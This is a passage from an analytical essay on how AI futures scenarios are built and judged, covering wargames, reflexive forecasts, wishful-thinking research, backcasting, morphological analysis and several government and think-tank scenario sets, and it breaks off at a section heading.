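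Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Games often went better when players paused development before anyone had AI that advanced. These observations suggest that it is easiest to decide to wait before anybody has something to deploy, and that the opportunity can pass unnoticed.

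Some results come from the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly a result of that rule. American teams that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which helps explain why they succeeded less often than Chinese teams. The facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players, including those who played the Chinese government, were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, and many worked in AI or were training to.

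A game can show that a series of understandable choices leads to an outcome nobody wanted, and it can expose a plan that works only if rivals do nothing. It cannot show how often real leaders would make those choices, so its results are not probabilities. OpenAI shelved a release over safety, which no team in the game did at the final stage. The two situations are not equivalent, because GPT-6.1 Astra is far less advanced than the game's most advanced AI, and shelving it did not let a rival win outright. On the other hand, a player who gambles on the last turn risks only losing a game.

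### AI futures as branching paths

In August 2026, Jedlička published the most direct case for contingency, a critique of a group of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička recommends modelling AI futures as branching social and technical paths instead.

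It identifies several ways a branch could arise. People act on what they believe AI is doing, so the public may turn against AI if they blame it for lay-offs, even those caused by bad management. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, while those whose pay depends on the AI industry defend it. Early technical choices may become hard to reverse, and countries with different institutions may adopt AI at different speeds. Some people may become attached to AI companions, while others feel controlled and rebel. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a point where the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists.

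Jedlička argues persuasively that planners who leave opposition out of a scenario need to explain why, but the paper is less useful for working out what opposition would achieve. Its best-known example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and mechanised weaving spread despite them. Most of the mechanisms can also push events in either direction. A failed revolt, for example, may strengthen the people it was directed against. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios, so a planner would still have to work out, for each branch, who acts, what would make them act and why the result would last.

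### Scenarios that change what they describe

*Reflexivity* is the effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example, customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips but became an industry target. Manufacturers worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress may similarly help bring it about by attracting money and talent.

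A prediction can also defeat itself. Suppose an AI disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and that warnings prompt precautions. If $p$ is the published probability, let the real one be

$$f(p) = 0.4 - 0.5p.$$

Suppose publishing a 40% forecast of an event lowers its chance to 20%, which makes the forecast wrong. If $f(p)$ is the event's chance after a forecast of $p$ is published, the only forecast that stays correct is the one where $p = f(p)$, about 27% in this example. With a self-fulfilling prediction, a higher forecast raises the chance instead. If $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, a forecaster who starts at 10% and keeps revising to match the new chance will climb to 50%. Nobody knows the real function for AI, or even whether a higher forecast would raise or lower the chance.

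Warnings are hard to score because readers may act on them. If a government reads a scenario about a disastrous race and negotiates a treaty that prevents it, the scenario will look mistaken ten years later, just as it would if the danger had never existed. To tell these cases apart, a historian has to find out whether anybody acted on the scenario. Scenario writers know that they may influence readers, and some write with that in mind. A company can attract investors by describing its product as unavoidable, and a campaigner can attract supporters by describing disaster as close.

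## How are preferred futures kept apart from likely ones?

A scenario writer can favour one future without writing anything false, most simply by choosing the assumptions. *AI in 2035* is open about including "a pinch of hope", so readers shouldn't mistake it for a forecast. It also starts from a few assumptions that it calls mild, including that there will be no fundamental leap towards AGI. That assumption contributes more to the scenario's hopefulness than the cheerful details do, because it rules out most of the futures that frighten people.

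Scenario writers can also make the future look worse than they expect it to be. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the UK Government Office for Science, deliberately leaves out new British policies and any largely benign future so that officials can test their own policies against five difficult scenarios. It states that a better future is plausible. Readers who treat the five scenarios as a sample of what is likely will therefore be more pessimistic than the people who wrote them.

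A scenario's name can also imply a preference. GO-Science called one of its five scenarios "AI Disappoints" because in it AI improves slowly and investors lose interest. The name reflects the investors' view, but members of the public who discussed all five scenarios liked this one best. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) instead names futures by the size of AI's effect, so a "low" scenario is one in which new AI changes little. This lets readers decide for themselves whether that outcome would be good.

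Where a scenario ends affects how it reads as much as its name does. For example, a scenario might have AI systems doing more than half of all office work by 2030. If it ends that year, with record profits and thousands of clerks out of work, it reads as a warning. If it continues to 2036, by which time most of the clerks have found better jobs, it reads as a success, even though the events up to 2030 are the same.

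Talk of inevitability can also win a speaker investors or supporters. At a meeting of the OECD's AI experts, one participant said that big technology companies often drive discussion of AGI to help secure funding (OECD, 2024). *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, introduces two scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". A forecast can be correct even if the speaker benefits from it, but planners should ask both sides for evidence.

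### Does wanting something make people expect it?

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Voters may have believed what they wanted to believe, but what they knew about a candidate could also have shaped both their preference and their expectation, and some people come to prefer whoever they think will win.

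Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments that can separate these explanations. They define *desirability bias* as the causal effect of a preference on an expectation. They included only studies in which the experimenter varied how desirable the outcome was and participants could not influence the outcome. In the typical experiment, people learn what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict the draw.

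| Events | Form of the answer | People | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | It will or won't happen | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 286 | $g$ = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Real-world events | Probability or confidence | 409 | $g$ = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if half of the participants predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 69% predict one when it would earn them money. The measure $g$ is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and a value of 0.2 counts as small. Preferences therefore clearly affected yes-or-no predictions about cards but had no detectable effect on probability estimates. In about half of the card studies that asked for probabilities, people were slightly less optimistic about the outcome they wanted.

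Guessing probably explains much of this difference. When half the cards are marked, people have no reason to predict either result, so they pick the one they want. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl describe a later test with trivia questions, in which some answers paid better than others. The bias was essentially zero unless the questions were so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible. On this evidence, asking "Will AI cause mass unemployment by 2035, yes or no?" invites more wishful thinking than asking for a probability.

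The laboratory stakes were small, often a few dollars. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, tested stronger preferences by asking 386 American football fans to predict results throughout most of the 2008 season. The fans earned more for accurate predictions and saw the results every week. Even so, they were 19% more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, or 16% after allowing for how good and how familiar the teams were. They picked their favourites to win 69% of the time, but those teams won only half their games. Over the season the fans got better at telling which games their team would win, yet they remained just as overoptimistic. This is the best evidence that feedback alone doesn't remove the bias. It is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment, because nobody can assign people a favourite team at random. It is also limited to win-or-lose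 predictions, which had already shown a bias in the laboratory.

Fear can distort expectations in either direction. People sometimes lower their hopes so that a loss will hurt less, which psychologists call bracing for loss, and some avoid optimism because they feel it tempts fate. Krizan and Windschitl also describe Vosgerau's hypothesis that people mistake their agitation about an outcome for a sign that it is likely, which would make both wanted and dreaded outcomes seem more probable than neutral ones. If this holds for AI, utopia and catastrophe will both seem likelier than they are, and dull futures will get too little attention. As a remedy, one of the OECD's experts proposed writing scenarios about "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities advance dramatically while old faults such as made-up answers remain. These scenarios would help even if Vosgerau's hypothesis doesn't hold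 for AI.

None of these experiments was about AI. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. A scenario for 2040 won't be tested soon, so the bias could be larger there than in predictions about a football season.

### Visioning, backcasting and three horizons

Some methods avoid the problem by starting from an openly stated preference. In *visioning*, a group describes a future it wants in enough detail that other people can say whether they want it too, and considers how likely it is later. For *backcasting*, GO-Science recommends building a timeline from the chosen future back to the present, asking what has to happen at each date, and linking the steps that depend on one another. Planners then separate the steps they control from those they can only influence. GO-Science recommends working backwards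 because people who start from today tend to assume that present conditions will last. Backcasting can also start from a future that people fear, which produces a list of warning signs.

Suppose a government's goal is that, from the end of 2031, no company may release a frontier AI model in the country until inspectors whom the company neither chose nor paid have tested it. A short backcast might run as follows.

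| By | What has to have happened | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The finance minister has paid for an inspectorate that can hire people who understand the models | Decision |
| 2029 | The legislature has passed a law that lets inspectors delay a release | Decision |
| 2028 | A frightening but harmless failure has made untested models a public issue | Luck |
| 2027 | Developers have given outside researchers enough access to work out reliable tests | Decision |
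| Throughout | Training a frontier model still takes a huge site, so there are few developers to inspect | Trend |

The 2028 step is the weak point because the government cannot arrange a harmless failure, and a harmful one might lead to a ban instead of inspections. The government therefore needs another way to get the law through. The trend is also less secure than it looks, because owners have committed to new data centres only until about early 2028. If growth stopped after that, smaller developers could catch up, and inspectors would have to find many more companies.

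For illustration, give the trend a 90% chance, each decision 70% and the lucky event 50%, in each case assuming that the other steps go as planned. The chance that everything happens is

$$0.9 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.15.$$

Other routes might lead to the same goal, so this is the chance of the path and not of the goal.

*Three horizons* is a way to discuss the change from a present system to a preferred one. The first horizon is the way things work now, the third is the future people want, and the second is the disputed period between them, when people try out new arrangements. Here the first horizon is companies testing their own models, and the third is the independent inspectorate. Voluntary audits, such as those promised in September's White House accord, belong to the second. They could produce the trained staff and the tests that the inspectorate would need, or they could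 reassure legislators enough that nobody passes the law. The method requires planners to ask which of these effects a particular innovation will have. Like visioning, it is not a forecast that the third horizon will arrive.

### What three AI projects claim

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published two AI scenarios in 2025. In the *Tool AI* pathway, developers build powerful, controllable systems with little ability to act on their own, hoping to get many of AGI's benefits without its risks. In the *d/acc* pathway (named for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise technologies that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts, then revised them in response to the experts' comments.

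The Foresight Institute describes each scenario as "plausible given specific conditions", which is a claim about feasibility and doesn't cover how likely the conditions are. Tool AI, for example, requires developers to hold back from building agents at a time when agents sell well. *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the institute's announcement on LessWrong, adds that the scenarios are neither predictions nor endorsements, but they are clearly not neutral. The Future of Life Institute lists them in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, and its podcast presents them as a way to steer towards better outcomes. The Foresight Institute did ask others about likelihood by having the forecasting site Metaculus publish questions about milestones in each pathway. It offered a $5,000 prize for the best comments on the questions, which rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

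The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, has written five scenarios about the governance of AGI up to 2035. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes them as possible futures that range "from failure to success". This description ranks the scenarios by desirability and claims only that they are possible. The ranking depends on the project's own standard of success. Jerome Glenn, one of the five scenario authors, also wrote a book on global AGI governance and chaired an expert panel on the subject for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. A reader who doubts that AGI needs a global authority might judge some of the successes to be failures, or the reverse.

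Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis starts more explicitly from a preference. A *theory of victory* describes how humanity could avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction, permanent loss of control over its future, or lasting dystopia. A *threat model* describes how such a catastrophe could happen. Katzke finds far less published work on theories of victory than on threat models, and thinks theories of victory may be more useful because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

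Katzke proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, should guide action and should be sustainable. The last condition rules out merely holding the risk at a low level. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the yearly risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total risk would stay below 10% however long humanity lasted. A theory of victory therefore presents a future as desirable by definition and as feasible if it passes the plausibility test, but that future can still be improbable. Katzke also warns that reducing existential risk from AI is not the same as making the future go well, since a strategy could reduce that risk but forgo AI's help against other dangers.

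### The public's view in the UK study

GO-Science asked members of the public, as well as experts, about its scenarios. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, choosing people with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each took part in two workshops. In the first, held in person, they discussed how much weight to give to safety, capability, widespread use and constraints on AI. Facilitators then showed them summaries of the five scenarios with illustrative material and asked about the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each. In the second workshop, held online, participants ranked the risks and opportunities and discussed who should act on them.

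The participants all agreed that safety came first. They preferred "AI Disappoints" because it didn't frighten them and avoided the main dangers of the other four scenarios. Some were content to accept the wasted money. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". But the participants also wanted AI to be capable enough to do some good, and several would have relaxed the constraints a little to allow that.

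When the same people judged plausibility, they regarded the job losses and public backlash in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" as inevitable, though they disliked them. They disagreed about whether "AI Disappoints" was realistic. Some remembered earlier hypes that had come to nothing, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing. AI's abilities have since grown much faster than "AI Disappoints" described. People can therefore prefer one future and expect another, at least when they are asked about preference and plausibility separately.

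GO-Science had deliberately made all five futures difficult, so the participants' favourite was only the least bad option. Facilitators reminded them of this several times. The design probably also made risks easier to picture than benefits, although the participants had voiced more worry than excitement before they saw any scenario. The 32 participants were too few to represent a country, and GO-Science called for a much larger exercise.

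### Whose preferences count?

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts, over twice the number of people who took part in the workshops. Experts are well placed to judge whether AI agents could run a payroll department by 2030, but they have no special authority on whether that would be good, and payroll clerks have more at stake. GO-Science accepts that some of the main choices are contested, including how fast AI should develop, whether anybody should be able to download the most powerful models, and how to share the gains.

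The Millennium Project argues that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. It surveyed 335 people in 65 countries about possible rules and kept the questionnaire open for weeks so they could revise their answers after reading other people's reasons. The respondents were geographically diverse but much less varied by occupation, since they were futurists, diplomats and AGI experts. Funders can also influence which questions researchers ask. According to *Future AI* (2026), the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for the first phase of the project's work, which consisted of interviews and surveys with AGI leaders.

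Asking more people which future they prefer will not produce a single answer, and averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. If a clerk, a shareholder and a patient waiting for a new drug rate the same scenarios, a future that one of them finds intolerable can get the same average as one that all three find mediocre. Publishing each group's ratings separately is more informative.

### Scoring likelihood and desirability separately

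The usual safeguard is to rate each scenario's likelihood and desirability separately. One group estimates the likelihood, preferably as a probability, because yes-or-no answers are more prone to wishful thinking. Other people, who have not seen those estimates, then rate how much they would welcome the scenario. The OECD took roughly this approach. Its experts first described desirable and undesirable futures and listed 21 possible benefits of AI and 38 risks. The OECD then planned a separate exercise with a forecasting company, in which the experts and superforecasters would estimate probabilities.

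One objection is that the two scores cannot be independent if the planner can affect the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so can reasonably expect a better result. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review for this reason. GO-Science cautions against both overstating a single government's influence and assuming that it has none.

Breaking the estimate into steps answers part of the objection. Suppose the planner in the backcast above is the finance minister and is determined to fund the inspectorate. The chance of that step rises from 70% to nearly 100%, and the chance of the whole path rises from about 15% to 22%. The minister's wish justifies only that change, so a colleague who opposes the plan but has the same information should give the same chances for the developers, the lucky event and the trend.

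The legislature's decision is harder to estimate impartially, because a minister who cares about the law will lobby for it, and the chance that it passes depends on how much the minister lobbies. Any single estimate therefore reflects the minister's wishes, but the minister can write down two estimates, one assuming no lobbying and one assuming a stated amount.

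## How is a handful of scenarios chosen from many combinations?

Planners have to choose scenarios before anyone can rate them for likelihood or desirability. Each yes-or-no driver doubles the number of possible combinations, so two drivers give four, five give 32 and nine give 512. A minister or a company board can test a plan against perhaps five scenarios. Planners therefore either consider very few drivers from the start or list many combinations and cut them down.

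### The two-by-two matrix

A common shortcut is to take the two drivers that seem most uncertain, give each one two extreme outcomes, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this for employment in 2030. Its two drivers are how fast AI improves and how many workers have the skills to use it.

| | Many workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
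|---|---|---|
| AI improves exponentially | *Supercharged Progress*: many jobs vanish, but new ones appear fast and people direct groups of AI agents | *The Age of Displacement*: companies automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment jumps |
| AI improves gradually | *Co-Pilot Economy*: AI mostly helps people with the work they already do | *Stalled Progress*: a few companies and regions gain, while routine jobs disappear |

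Four boxes are easy to remember, but comparing two in the same row would isolate the effect of workers' skills only if the boxes were otherwise alike, and here they are not. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap. In The Age of Displacement, a handful of companies control the leading models, the computing power and the data, and they set the price of automation. Ownership is not an axis, but it could account for much of the difference in unemployment. A labour minister who compares the two boxes may conclude that training prevents mass unemployment, when competition policy might do as much to prevent it.

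The set also omits a future in which AI improves gradually and investors stay calm, because both scenarios with slow AI progress include a fall in the market value of AI companies. Robotics is on neither axis, although the World Economic Forum calls its convergence with AI "a critical uncertainty" for both manual and office workers.

A matrix also keeps all four scenarios, even if one is implausible. Supercharged Progress, for example, needs a radical redesign of education and training to take effect within about four years, while AI keeps changing which skills are worth teaching. Perhaps that could happen, but the method doesn't require anyone to check.

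### Listing every combination

*Morphological analysis* starts from more drivers, lists every combination of their states, and removes the inconsistent ones. Analysts usually test small groups of states, because judging each whole combination would take too long. Three drivers from the office example are whether AI systems are reliable on long jobs, whether insurers cover the systems' mistakes, and whether the law requires a person to approve every contract. These have eight combinations. If the analyst decides that no insurer would cover an unreliable system, that one judgement removes two of the eight. With nine yes-or-no drivers there are 144 pairs of states, and ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

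The Centre for Future Generations used this method for a set of AI scenarios completed in April 2025. Its team says it began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although its printed lists contain only 22. Keeping all 25 would have produced more than 33 million combinations. The team kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another. It left out "upstream" factors, such as a public backlash or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which act mainly through the nine, and "downstream" factors, such as job losses, which mostly follow from them. As a result, job losses, the World Economic Forum's whole subject, cannot distinguish one of the Centre's combinations from another.

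| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | Agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge their work |
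| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP |
| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most powerful models |

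### Four exclusion rules

The team then wrote four rules for discarding combinations.

| Reason | Combination that the rule removes |
|---|---|
| Alignment matters less if AI cannot automate AI research | No automated research, no scalable alignment |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead cannot coexist without an agreement | Front-runner, narrow lead, no agreement |
| Powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale are less relevant to policy | Open models, no guardrails |
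| Governments would not race without the gains from automated research | Race, no automated research |

Anyone can check how many combinations survive. No rule mentions useful agents, so both answers remain. Open models and guardrails keep three of their four combinations. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement keep seven of eight. Automated research, alignment and the race keep five of eight: all four that include automated research and only one that doesn't. The total is

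$$2 \times 3 \times 7 \times 5 = 210.$$

Some of the rules do not remove the combinations their explanations describe. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the rule about open models is meant to remove futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. As printed, it removes futures in which open models lack adequate guardrails, which are the ones where misuse is most likely. This is probably a notation error, since one of the published endings is about hackers who strip the safeguards from an open model. The total is 210 combinations whether or not the rule is reversed, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

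The Centre dropped harmless open models because misuse is more relevant to policy and the team wanted fewer scenarios, "not because it is unlikely" that such models could exist. On these grounds, the rule removed 70 of the 280 combinations that would otherwise have remained. Readers who notice that no scenario includes powerful and mostly harmless open models could easily assume that the team found such a future implausible.

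The list of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the front-runner rule defines it as at least a year. Only the first definition makes sense of the rule, because an American developer cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. If the front-runner is Chinese, however, the leading American developer is behind, which counts as less than a year ahead, so both answers can be "yes" without contradiction. Taken literally, the rule therefore removes every future in which a Chinese developer gets a year ahead and no safety agreement exists.

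The alignment rule also removes too much. If alignment makes little difference without automated research, an analyst would normally merge the solved and unsolved cases. The printed rule deletes the unsolved case and keeps the solved one. In every surviving future without automated research, somebody has thus worked out how to align AI systems that people can no longer judge. The situation in which the team was writing, with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, is not among the 210. (Merging the cases would have left 210 as well.)

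The rule about the race depends on a judgement about governments. Two governments might start enormous AI projects because they *expect* AI to automate research, long before it does. This rule and the one about alignment also raise the share of combinations that include automated research, from half of the original 512 to 168 of the 210 survivors, or 80%. That share is not a probability, because it depends on which rules the analysts wrote. The Centre chose not to assign probabilities.

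### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

Reducing 512 combinations to 210 was easier than the next step, in which the team grouped the 210 into about ten archetypes through discussion. It first decided which states of the world the set must include, such as a conflict between the United States and China. It described the typical case as automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement, which fit 24 of the 210 combinations. The team then asked whether varying the other parameters, such as open models or alignment, would change what a policymaker ought to do. If not, it moved those variations into other scenarios.

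Twenty experts from outside industry reviewed the work, and their comments changed the set of scenarios in ways that did not come from the table of combinations. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after hearing the case for a long, tense standoff between blocs, it wrote both endings. It also revised an ending in another scenario because Chinese developers had released competitive open models.

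The finished set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings that share a history up to a distinctive event. In Plateau, for example, a company makes one last, enormous training run in 2027. The run either disappoints and investors leave, or it succeeds, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, and criminals get hold of the open model.

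The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the version for general readers, introduces the five scenarios with only two variables: whether AI advances fast or gradually, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it. These form a two-by-two matrix, so at least two scenarios must share a box. The matrix does less harm as a summary than it would have as a starting point, because the team had already considered the other parameters and readers can find them in the stories.

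### The two British editions

GO-Science searched fewer combinations for its first set of AI scenarios, developed in 2023. Its team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Giving each of the five two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The team considered the two-ended axes unrealistic, so at the end it scored each scenario from 1 to 5 to restore intermediate values.

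There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, and the five need to work well together. Having experts vote for individual scenarios is less suited to this than it seems, because the most popular ones may resemble each other. GO-Science reduced this risk by asking for a diverse final set.

The first edition also listed some background changes common to all five scenarios. Models would become more capable, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and more services would include machine learning. These are predetermined elements in Wack's sense, or at least candidates.

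The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the framework but has six uncertainties. It separates job displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. With two extremes for each uncertainty, there would be 64 possible combinations. The methodology chapter describes how combinations were listed and voted on for the original scenarios, but not for the new ones. For the new edition, the team reviewed the old uncertainties and rewrote the scenarios using new evidence, workshops and peer review.

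The new set also has three technology trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The five scenarios score as follows.

| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
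|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex scores access in Slow Burn as 2 instead of 3.) AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, while only half of the people AI replaces in Transformation Economy find new work. The two scenarios also differ on access and cooperation, so it is hard to tell why their employment outcomes differ, as with the World Economic Forum's boxes.

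Scores are not comparable across the editions because the scale changed. "AI Wild West" scored 3 for capability in the first edition, and its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 in the new one. The low end of the old scale described systems that respond only when someone calls on them. The first edition called that low end extreme but plausible, but AI agents had passed it by 2026, less than three years later. The low end of the new scale describes systems that can automate many digital tasks.

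The first edition had only difficult futures, so the second added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. To make room, it merged two scenarios about highly capable AI into Take-Off. One of those, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", had combined the highest score for capability with a low score for use. No scenario in the new set has that combination, since all those that score 3 or more for capability score 4 or 5 for adoption.

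The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, because of laws, habits or restricted access, but none of its five scenarios includes this combination. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this future, and it deserves a place in the set given how slowly firms' use of AI has grown. A department that tests its policies against the five scenarios will not find out how those policies would fare if AI were very capable but little used. The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the set further by assuming high capability and using only the last three scenarios. It did rethink adoption for the health service, which may restore some of what the five scenarios leave out.

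One of the new edition's key findings also conflicts with one of its scenarios. The team expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete there. Continued concentration is therefore a forecast rather than a predetermined element of this set.

### When one driver depends on another

Exclusion rules work for combinations that cannot occur, but most drivers only make one another more or less likely. The 2026 British edition lists such tendencies. For instance, people are more willing to use AI that they consider secure, and wider use tends to displace more workers. Some influences could go either way, as highly capable AI might start an arms race or push governments to cooperate.

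*Cross-impact balances* turn these tendencies into scores. Experts judge how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. A combination is consistent if every driver is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of the other drivers.

Augmented Growth makes a good test, with scores invented for illustration. Suppose high security adds 1 to the case for high job displacement, since secure systems need less supervision, and high adoption adds 2. High displacement then scores 3. If low displacement always gets the opposite score, it gets −3. Augmented Growth has high security, high adoption and low displacement, so it fails, although no pair of its states is impossible. The scenario's story supplies the missing causes: law and custom keep people involved in most tasks, and computing power is scarce. If these subtract 3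 and 1, high displacement scores

$$1 + 2 - 3 - 1 = -1,$$

low displacement scores 1, and the combination becomes consistent. The calculation also shows how fragile it is. If computing power became plentiful, the scores would tie at zero, and any loosening of the law would tip the balance towards displacement.

This takes more expert judgement than ruling out pairs. With nine drivers, experts have to consider 72 one-way influences. Adding the scores also makes the questionable assumption that the effects of a legal obstacle and a chip shortage can add up or cancel out as if they were measured in the same unit.

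*AI Alternative Futures*, Kyle Kilian's questionnaire for a model of AI risk, divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of development, the kind of developer and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, 46 in all, which makes about 15 million combinations. Respondents rate how plausible each condition is and how it would affect stability, technical safety or international security. Kilian designed the ratings to add likelihood and impact to a morphological model, so that an analyst could look first at combinations that are both plausible and dangerous.

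However, ratings of single conditions do not measure how likely those conditions are to occur together. Suppose respondents give a government-led arms race and widespread international safety norms a 40% chance each. Multiplying the two gives a 16% chance of both, but the real chance is surely much lower, because governments in an arms race are unlikely to keep such norms. The model still needs a check that the conditions in each scenario are consistent with one another.

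*Scenario network mapping* represents dependence as arrows. About 20 people spend several days in a workshop producing 30 to 50 small scenarios and linking each one to those it could lead to. Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed using it to map routes to human-level AI, partly because of problems with an earlier attempt. In 2009, 13 specialists met to agree on a road map, but they tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and they produced only a set of milestones. A network can include rival routes, so participants don't have to agree on the best one.

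Each item in the network is a small story that contains smaller ones and forms part of larger ones, so forty items are not comparable to forty complete futures. No board could test a plan against every path through them. The network is more useful for finding developments that many paths share, which are good candidates for close watching.

### Generating a diverse set by computer

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that morphological analysis and cross-impact balances describe where the world ends up but not how it gets there. Their program, also called Polyscene, builds chains of events instead. The analyst describes the present, the actors and what they want, and the events that could happen. Each event has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The analyst can also impose rules on the whole chain. For example, in a simplified version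 of the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo can last only as long as the exporting countries act together.

The program then looks for every final combination of driver states that it can reach within a *budget*, a maximum number of events, and returns one scenario for each, so the set contains no duplicates. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones. It can also run again whenever conditions change, which is hard to do with a three-day workshop.

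Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on wars and shipping, not on AI. The war test started with six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 conceivable outcomes. With a limit of five events, the program found eight scenarios. Five pairs go to war across those scenarios, and they include all three wars that broke out among these countries in the next five years. In the shipping test, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

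If each of the three wars involved a single pair, five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But many people who followed the news in 2021 could also have beaten chance, because they knew which countries were hostile to each other. Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, when they could already know which wars had happened. A test on events that haven't happened yet would be much more convincing.

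The budget does most of the selecting. Suppose an analyst applied the same idea to the Centre for Future Generations' nine parameters, starting with every answer at "no" and letting each event change one answer to "yes". A budget of two events would reach at most

$$1 + 9 + 36 = 46$$

of the 512 combinations, and a budget of three would reach 130. Somebody still has to choose the budget, and somebody has to cut 46 outcomes to a number that people can use. Different endings are not necessarily *usefully* different either, since two scenarios may differ on one driver that has no bearing on the decision. And the program can only combine the events that it is given. If the analyst never writes in the possibility of a Chinese developer taking the lead, the set will be diverse and that future will still be missing.

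## How does one trend become several scenarios with numbers?

Planners can also build several scenarios from a single trend by keeping its starting point and varying how they assume it continues. The scenarios then differ mainly in pace, and each has a figure that can later be checked against measurements. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios of this kind.

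### The OECD's four scenarios

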